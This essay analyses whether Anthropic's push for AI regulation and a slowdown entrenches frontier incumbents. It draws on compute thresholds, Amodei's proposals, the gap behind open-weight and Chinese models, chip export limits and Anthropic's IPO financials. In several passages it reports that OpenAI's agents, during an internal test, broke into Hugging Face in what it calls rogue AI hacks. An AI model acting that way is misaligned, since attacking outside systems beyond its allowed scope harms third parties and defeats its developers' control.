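A computing threshold assumes that the most capable models are also the ones that took the most computing to train. Kaplan (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosing on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases considerably fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

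*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. SB 53 counts those stages too. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. In any case, Anthropic has published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it treats the law as applying to it.

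SB 53 applies to a whole company once one of its models passes the threshold, but whether the company must publish a report at release depends on the model being released. Under Kaplan's figures, Anthropic could release a model that advances the frontier without California requiring a report on it, though it might well publish one anyway, as it did before the law existed. A latecomer could also build a model close to the frontier without reaching the threshold, which weakens the claim that such laws keep latecomers out.

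The same figures can also put latecomers at a disadvantage. Anthropic gets good results from less computing because its researchers have found better methods, many of them secret. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a less experienced company needs twice as many for a model of the same ability. The newcomer's model, at 1.6 × 10²⁶, is above California's threshold, while Anthropic's is below it. A rule meant to identify dangerous models would then cover only the less efficient developer's model, even though both have the same ability. A newcomer with revenue below the separate revenue threshold would avoid the heavier duties but would still have to produce the release report.

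Lawmakers who want to cover the models Kaplan described would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in more latecomers. They would also have to keep lowering it as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. Anthropic's framework addresses this problem, suggesting that thresholds based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense. The framework's own threshold of 10²⁵ operations would presumably cover more of Anthropic's models than California's does, which would be an odd choice if the company were trying to put the burden on others.

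Kaplan's article was mainly about another way of measuring models. In November, Pachocki, at OpenAI, had proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it understood and could monitor its models well enough. Such a limit restricts the leaders first, because they reach it first, while a latecomer with a weaker model can carry on. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stages.

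### The "DMV for AI"

Three months before the slowdown call, Amodei set out the rules he wanted in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency or government-licensed private evaluators could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, strong security requirements and prompt reporting of incidents.

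He presents this as a change of mind about timing. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, so Anthropic argued for transparency first and supported SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Those laws mostly required companies to disclose information, which fits his account. The new proposal goes much further and would cost all covered companies more.

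David Sacks, the White House adviser, called this kind of agency "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states and which Americans associate with long waits. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune newsletter of 18 August, traces the argument to a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei had spoken of Anthropic one day being the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic was using fear to get strict rules that only it could easily follow, at the expense of start-ups and open-source models. He added that companies would have to wait for approval of their models, and that China would not accept the same constraints.

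Unlike a fixed cost, a queue for approval burdens companies by delaying them. An incumbent can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but a company waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and may have less money to last through the delay. Computing thresholds help small companies here too, but a long queue could badly hurt a start-up whose first model is large enough to need testing.

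Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation. He also said rules should leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

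The exemptions are a good answer to Sacks about start-ups, and the framework's thresholds support Amodei. They are a weaker answer for companies that have raised billions but have not caught up. Even so, strict rules would carry a serious risk for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg figures that Kahn reports, its annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, so $50 million is less than seven hours' revenue. But if a blocked release cost the company 5% of its revenue for one month, it would lose about $270 million. An incumbent that wanted a cheap barrier against rivals would do better to ask for paperwork requirements than for a regulator with the power to stop its products.

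Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in late September that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Lonsdale would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, so self-interest does not explain his warning very well. But he also invests in many other technology companies, and the rules might hurt some of them.

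### What happened in other industries

Kahn defends regulation by arguing that other industries live with it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn concedes that chains probably find compliance easier than family businesses do, but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules. He makes the same argument about cars, saying regulation isn't the main reason that industry is concentrated.

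Amodei's comparison with aircraft fits frontier AI better than a comparison with restaurants, which are cheap to open and compete mainly with their neighbours, though it is less reassuring about competition. Flying has become extremely safe under strict certification, but two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all large passenger jets. This is mostly because of the enormous cost of designing an airliner, and certification adds to that cost.

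The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a better test, because it took effect across the EU on a single day, 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used, for advertising or audience measurement, before and after that date. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

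The small suppliers lost business partly because websites chose which suppliers to keep, and many seem to have felt safer with a big name. Compliance costs alone do not explain the losses. Something similar could happen in AI if banks and hospitals would only buy models that an approved evaluator had tested. An exemption would not help a start-up then, because it would have no test result to show customers.

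*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, found a larger effect on newcomers. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, it estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. The GDPR applies to developers of every size, with only minor concessions for small ones, so these results are a warning about rules without exemptions. They are much less relevant to SB 53, which leaves out nearly every developer.

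Drug regulation is the closest parallel to what Amodei proposed in June, since a company must prove a drug safe and effective before selling it. The United States tightened its requirements in 1962. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated that the stricter rules badly damaged research productivity at smaller American drug companies. He found that the largest companies also lost some productivity, but gained more in sales from the weaker competition. This is the pattern Salop and Scheffman described, and the large companies did not have to conspire to produce it. The rules applied to companies of every size, and many people would accept less competition in return for safer medicines.

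### Who writes the rules

How much a rule affects latecomers depends on details such as thresholds and deadlines, so it matters who drafts them. On 27 September the Associated Press published an analysis by Garance Burke, which ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The experts, analysts and former government evaluators Burke spoke to thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety procedures while no federal law existed. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that independent auditors should check the companies if the government would not regulate them.

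Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of threats to human existence pushed aside dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in war. The cost argument misses that a company that persuades lawmakers to concentrate on rogue AI may avoid rules on surveillance or on the environmental effects of data centres, whatever happens to its competitors. Yoo Ja-in's (2026) HuffPost Korea report on the analysis, *오픈AI·앤트로픽 'AI 신중론'은 결국 자사 이기주의일까* ("Is OpenAI's and Anthropic's 'AI caution' just corporate selfishness?"), gave this criticism as much space as the suspicion about investors.

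Anthropic repeated to Burke that it had long called for regulation. This addresses the timing of the call but not its content, since a company can ask for self-serving rules for years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training and said that safety starts with what companies do themselves.

Burke's interviews show that informed people suspect capture, but not that it has happened. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with David Moss. Under it, an accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and helped to cause the move. There is no federal law on frontier models, so there is not yet a finished policy to test.

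There is plenty of evidence that the companies are trying to influence federal legislation. By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for it, according to a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI (2026) also published its own. OpenAI released its blueprint on 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law.

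OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but asked the state to strengthen it in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If OpenAI had seen the law as a cheap barrier against latecomers, it would have had little reason to oppose it at first. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 November, the governor's office announced California's next steps towards compulsory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

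In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze would spare incumbents from stricter state laws. It could also help latecomers, because following one set of rules costs less than following several, and the saving matters more to a small company.

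Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. Safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Chen explains that this is because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and other agencies could not halt a model on their own. The draft would also have replaced some state laws.

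Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft bill put the company's June framework into legislative language and left out things the company would still like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and finds it unsatisfactory, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to revise the draft. The episode supports the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules it can easily follow, but it does not fit the claim that Anthropic wants rules too burdensome for others, because a latecomer could follow this draft nearly as easily.

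None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A new law would need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump has dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a hoax that helps China.

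## Whether a slowdown keeps the leaders ahead

A slowdown could protect the leading companies even if its rules cost little to follow, because whoever is ahead when everyone slows down stays ahead for longer. Lee Yoon-gu raised this suspicion on Newsway two days after Amodei's essay appeared. The suspicion is correct for some kinds of slowdown but not others, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell them apart.

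### A simple model of the lead

Suppose a leader and a follower improve their models at the same speed, and the leader is ahead by six months of full-speed progress.

| Who slows down | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level | Lead after 12 months, in months of full-speed progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 |
| Only the leader, to half speed | 6 months | 0 |
| Both, to half speed | 12 months | 6 |
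| Neither may pass the leader's present level | 6 months | 0 |

If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed alone, a follower that continues at full speed catches up in a year. If both slow to half speed, the difference between their models stays the same, but the follower needs twelve months instead of six to match the leader's current model. The critics' reading of the call as incumbent advantage therefore holds only if the rules also bind followers.

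Whether the leaders stay ahead also depends on the kind of rule. A limit on the rate of progress keeps developers in the same order, whereas a ceiling on ability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up without slowing down. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss works like a ceiling. In his September essay, Amodei asks for limits on the "rate" of unchecked progress, which sounds more like the first kind of rule.

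In November he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If the rule applied only to models more powerful than any already in use, only the leader would have to wait. But if it applied to any model more powerful than the developer's own last one, every developer would have to wait and their order would stay the same.

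Defenders of the call reply that a slowdown would restrain the leaders first and most. How true this is depends on the exemptions. Anthropic's proposed rules exempt less capable models. If a speed limit did the same, a follower below the cutoff could advance at full speed until it reached the cutoff, but one just behind the frontier would already be above it and would have to slow down with the leaders. The speed limit would then protect the leaders mainly from their closest competitors, who are also the most likely to take their customers.

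Followers may also move faster than leaders, since they can see what works. The time a follower needs to catch up is the lead divided by the difference in speed. A follower that is 25% faster closes a six-month gap in 24 months. If both halve their speed, the difference also halves, and catching up takes 48 months.

Some followers train their models on the answers of the leader's models. This method, called distillation, takes much less computing than learning the same things from scratch. A follower that relied on distillation would slow down whenever the leader did, because it would have nothing new to copy. Amodei thinks many Chinese developers are in this position. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, he writes that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If he is right, a leader that slows down alone risks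 less than the table suggests.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models. For each major open-weight model, it counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

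These figures grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Earlier open models were 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind at release, so the lag shows no steady trend. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the leaders' actual lead is larger.

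The gap is wider in cyberattacks, the ability that worried Amodei most after the Hugging Face incident. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has no reason to play down open models' progress. It also found that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. If both kinds of model improved at half their current rates, catching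 up would take about 21 months.

Such trends are a poor guide, though. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended a line of best fit on a different index and found that the gap would close on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka counted 93 days. Dborin had doubts about the result too, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

Some Chinese followers keep their weights private. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights and said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). "Open" and "Chinese" competitors are therefore overlapping but different groups. A ban on publishing weights would stop Amazon's Ergo but not Qwen4-Max, while a limit on chip sales to China would hinder Alibaba but not Amazon.

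A follower can take business from the leaders without catching up to them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research company SemiAnalysis, says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. It describes an industry fear that open models will remain good enough at a fraction of the price, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. In September, by Mozilla's count, the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much.

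Better methods make it cheaper to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a follower that matched the leader's present model in six months could run its equivalent for a little over a quarter of today's cost, and one that took twelve months could run it for less than a tenth. Epoch's estimate covers the cost of using models, but better methods also make them cheaper to train.

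The leader's costs fall too. But if a slowdown held back new abilities while existing ones kept getting cheaper, customers would have less reason to pay for the newest model, and low-priced followers could gain customers even if the leader stayed just as far ahead in ability. Lee Yoon-gu mentioned technical lead and market position together, but a slowdown could preserve the technical lead without protecting the market position.

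On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, without waiting for other companies to slow down. Nolan reports that it may extend the delay if its safety work hasn't gone well enough by January. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which it led Kimi K3.1 Pro. The delay will probably reduce Anthropic's lead by less than that, since it applies to training one model and not to all of the company's research. But under the critics' theory, a leader has no reason to slow down before its competitors have to.

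### Whether the essay is a case against open models

Berkowitz quotes Palihapitiya's charge that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source", but Amodei does not mention open-weight models in any of the essay's three steps.

The suspicion dates from a dispute in July, as Newspim's August headlines also show. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the debut of Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models and worried Silicon Valley. Jensen Huang of Nvidia then led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined, which left it alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

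Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed a ban that US officials were reportedly considering on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals or foreign armies, since it would restrict only legitimate American businesses. This counts against Palihapitiya's charge, because Amodei had publicly rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

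China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a comment in the Chinese state press, attributes the call to fear of competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's early work for the US military, its position on cybersecurity and its policy campaigns as parts of one strategy to build a story about safety that strengthens the company's market position.

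A better argument for Palihapitiya's view starts from the safety tests Amodei wants for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Suppose two models are equally good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer of the closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers and switch the model off. The developer of the open one can only train it to refuse, and users can often undo that training. If the test counts safeguards, the closed model may pass and the open one fail, even though the rule is the same for both. Amodei's June proposal would also let the government reverse a release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more of an open model before release.

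Amodei replies that this difference reflects a difference in risk. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a mistake is permanent. He also says the danger is the same whether an open model comes from China or anywhere else. He leaves it to testing to show whether open models are more dangerous, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer.

Huang argued in his letter that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. He accepts that his argument is much weaker for today's open models if they lack this ability.

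The lag between closed and open models also matters for safety. If open models are six to seven months behind in cyberattacks, defenders have about that long to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one. If the leaders slow down and open developers don't, defenders have less time. Amodei therefore has a safety reason to want the followers to slow down too, and it supports the same policy as the commercial motive his critics attribute to him.

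Amodei's critics have also proposed a slowdown that the leaders could not profit from. Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, wrote *An open letter to Dario* on the day the essay appeared. Gold (2026) takes Amodei to be sincere and asks him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of its Claude Fable models on the day it released them. Companies would presumably spend less on developing frontier models if competitors could run each new one without paying its developer.

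Gold's law would cost the leaders a great deal but do little about the dangers Amodei describes. It exempts internal and research models, and inside the companies, AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's agents were also in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the law, nobody could recall a dangerous model once it reached the market. Amodei could refuse Gold's offer for purely commercial reasons or purely for safety, so a refusal would be weak evidence of his motives.

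### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to China

President Trump said that only China would welcome a slowdown, Jung Seung-pil reported. The remark amounts to the objection that a slowdown would give away the American lead. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both describe a case in which only the leader slows down, and they would be right about a slowdown that bound only American companies.

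Such a slowdown could still hold back Anthropic's trailing American rivals, such as Meta and Amazon, while Moonshot and Alibaba caught up. In that sense, Trump and the critics of regulatory capture could both be right, since they have different rivals in mind. But Moonshot's models also compete for Anthropic's customers, so protection from Amazon would help Anthropic much less if American businesses could switch to an equally good Chinese model.

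David Sacks suggested that companies that think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is dangerous should agree not to develop it. This would test their sincerity, because they would lose their lead. But unless Chinese companies joined in, it would also bring about the outcome Trump warns against.

Amodei accepts much of Trump's premise. He writes in the September essay, discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he fears, China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

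A leader that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead before rivals catch up. With a three-month lead, American companies could run at half speed for six months, which would leave them three months behind where they would otherwise have been and level with China. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, so even the six-to-seven-month lead that Barry found in cyberattacks would not be enough.

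In November, Amodei briefly answered the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and accepts this answer. The advantage is probably large enough to allow for Anthropic's six weeks, but a year-long slowdown would need either China's agreement or slower progress in China.

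It may be hard to get China to agree to the terms Amodei has in mind. A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would keep China in second place, and Chinese leaders could object to it for the same reason that Kim Sung-hoon of Upstage objected on Korea's behalf. Under the Cold War missile treaties that Amodei cites, a country below the cap may build up to it. A cap on AI capability would be closer to those treaties and more attractive to China, but the Americans would lose their lead. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Around a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

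Bauschard doubts that anyone can say how large the lead is. One country may have the best model while another puts AI into more factories, vehicles and weapons, and a small advantage on benchmarks doesn't by itself lead to military domination. Raschka's 93 days is the gap between two scores, which makes it a weak basis for deciding how long a country can safely slow down. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who saw one coming might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while they still could.

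### Chip export limits as a competitive tool

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would slow Chinese companies. Suppose again that American companies lead by three months and drop to half speed. If a chip shortage holds Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, they need twelve months to catch up instead of six, and the Americans gain six months for safety work instead of three. If the shortage holds them to half speed too, they never catch up.

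This is why Amodei can call for both a slowdown and tighter chip limits without contradicting himself. In his July statement, he called for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and for action against smuggling and large-scale distillation. Sarah Heck repeated the chip demand on the day of the September essay. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backed three chip-control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) in November.

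Chip limits also fit the critique well, because an AI company with no interest in safety might well ask for them. They cost Anthropic almost nothing and might leave more chips for American buyers, whereas most safety rules cost an incumbent something, even if they cost its rivals more. Nvidia bears much of the loss from chip limits, which gives Huang a commercial reason to oppose them.

But they do nothing to hold back OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's largest rivals. They also work slowly, since Chinese companies can keep using their existing chips and selling their existing models. Amodei's stated reason does not depend on sales either. He writes that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army and security services, and such a model would never compete with Claude for customers.

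How much the controls slow China is uncertain. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, that a lack of computing power holds them back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, because new methods soon spread between the countries. It concludes that America's advantage in chips should outweigh the slowing effect of some safety rules.

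Kaplan's disclosure in December weakens this argument somewhat. If Anthropic could advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a shortage of chips may not keep a skilled competitor far behind, although developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. According to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, the Chinese company Zhipu built a recent model with Huawei's chips and offers it much more cheaply than comparable American models. The commentary suggests that looser controls may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. Amodei thinks it may well be imminent, so their disagreement is partly about the timing of AI progress rather than about trade.

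Trump has meanwhile loosened the export controls. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is powerful but well short of the company's best. According to Brookings, sales to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, sellers must check that buyers are not military, and the government collects 25% of the price. If Anthropic is right about what holds Chinese companies back, these sales speed them up, so American companies could slow down for less time without losing the lead Trump wants them to keep.

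## What slower development does to a company's accounts

Kwon Young-jeon of Yonhap relayed the argument that a slowdown would improve AI companies' accounts by reducing what they spend on training. But people who buy shares in a fast-growing company are mostly paying for its future revenue, and a slowdown could reduce that revenue by much more than the company saves on training.

### The saving and what it costs

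Training cost here means what a developer spends to create a model, and running cost means what it spends on computing to answer customers with the finished model. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that some economists compare AI to railways because training a frontier model is expensive but asking it a question is cheap. Lee Goo-soon (2026), in *If AI Is Given Away for Free, Who Will Build the Industry?*, points out that every question uses chips and electricity, so running costs rise with the number of users.

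Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of doing business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on financing. American accounting rules generally make companies count research spending as a cost when it happens, even if the resulting model earns money for years. A company that spends less on training therefore reports a higher operating profit almost immediately, while any resulting loss of sales comes later.

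The figures in this example are invented.

| | Full speed | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue this year | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | 40 | 40 |
| Training costs | 50 | 30 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Operating profit | −10 | 10 |
| Revenue next year | 200 | 150 |
| Company's value at ten times next year's revenue | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Cutting training spending from 50 to 30 turns a loss of 10 into a profit of 10. If slower progress also reduces next year's revenue from 200 to 150, and investors value the company at ten times that revenue, its value falls from 2,000 to 1,500. It would stay at 2,000 only if investors paid more than 13 times next year's revenue, which they might do if they trusted a profitable company more.

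The slower company does better if investors look only at profit. It loses 50 of revenue next year but also avoids 20 of running costs, so its profit falls by 30. If it spends 20 less on training in each of the two years, it saves 40, and its total profit over the two years is 10 higher.

The argument is also stronger if all developers slow down together. In the example, the model earns 60 a year after running costs, so it takes ten months to earn back the 50 spent on training it. If a competitor's better model takes its customers after six months, the original model has earned only 30. If all developers slow down and the model sells for a full year, it earns 60. A company that slows down alone doesn't get this benefit, because its competitors still release new models as quickly as before.

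Thompson (2026) thinks in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call may be sincere, but that a slowdown would also be strategically useful because it would give the frontier companies time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models cause. One such overhang may be the gap between what a model can already do and what customers use it for. A company that closed this gap could increase its revenue without training a new model.

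### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the main figures. Sacra, a research company, gives the first quarter's revenue, and that quarter's loss can be calculated from the half-year total.

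| 2026, in billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating profit per $100 of revenue | −$35 | $8 | −$3 |

Anthropic went from losing $35 on every $100 of revenue in the first quarter to making $8 in the second, without slowing down. Its costs rose by about 65%, but its revenue rose by 144%. Growth improved the accounts much more in three months than the training cut does in the invented example.

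Revenue growth then fell to 47% in the third quarter, and Anthropic made a loss again. The company attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

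Headlines also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of this to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did, so this part of the loss has nothing to do with the cost of training.

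Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is $55 for every $100 of revenue, compared with $90 in the invented example. The total covers both training and running costs, so it doesn't show how much a slowdown could save. But Anthropic could have broken even in the first half by spending about 8% less on computing, if its revenue had stayed the same.

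This supports the critics, because a fairly small cut would have let Anthropic report a profit. But the company's value depends much more on its growth than on that profit. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $80 billion in October, so investors would be paying roughly 19 to 25 times that. Even at the lower valuation, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion, about 26 times the third-quarter operating loss.

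When the press reported in October that Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value, or about $60 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz thinks the fall was that small only because traders already knew the company had had a difficult period.

The price of the new shares also matters more to Anthropic than the size of its loss. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Each extra dollar per share would raise about $800 million, more than the company's operating loss in the third quarter. A small profit could have helped raise the price, but a forecast of slower growth could easily have lowered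 it by more.

Anthropic wasn't short of cash either. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the third quarter's operating costs about eight times without any sales.

### How much of the spending could stop

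By the time of the November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that the company must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The remaining $448 billion or so is due by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

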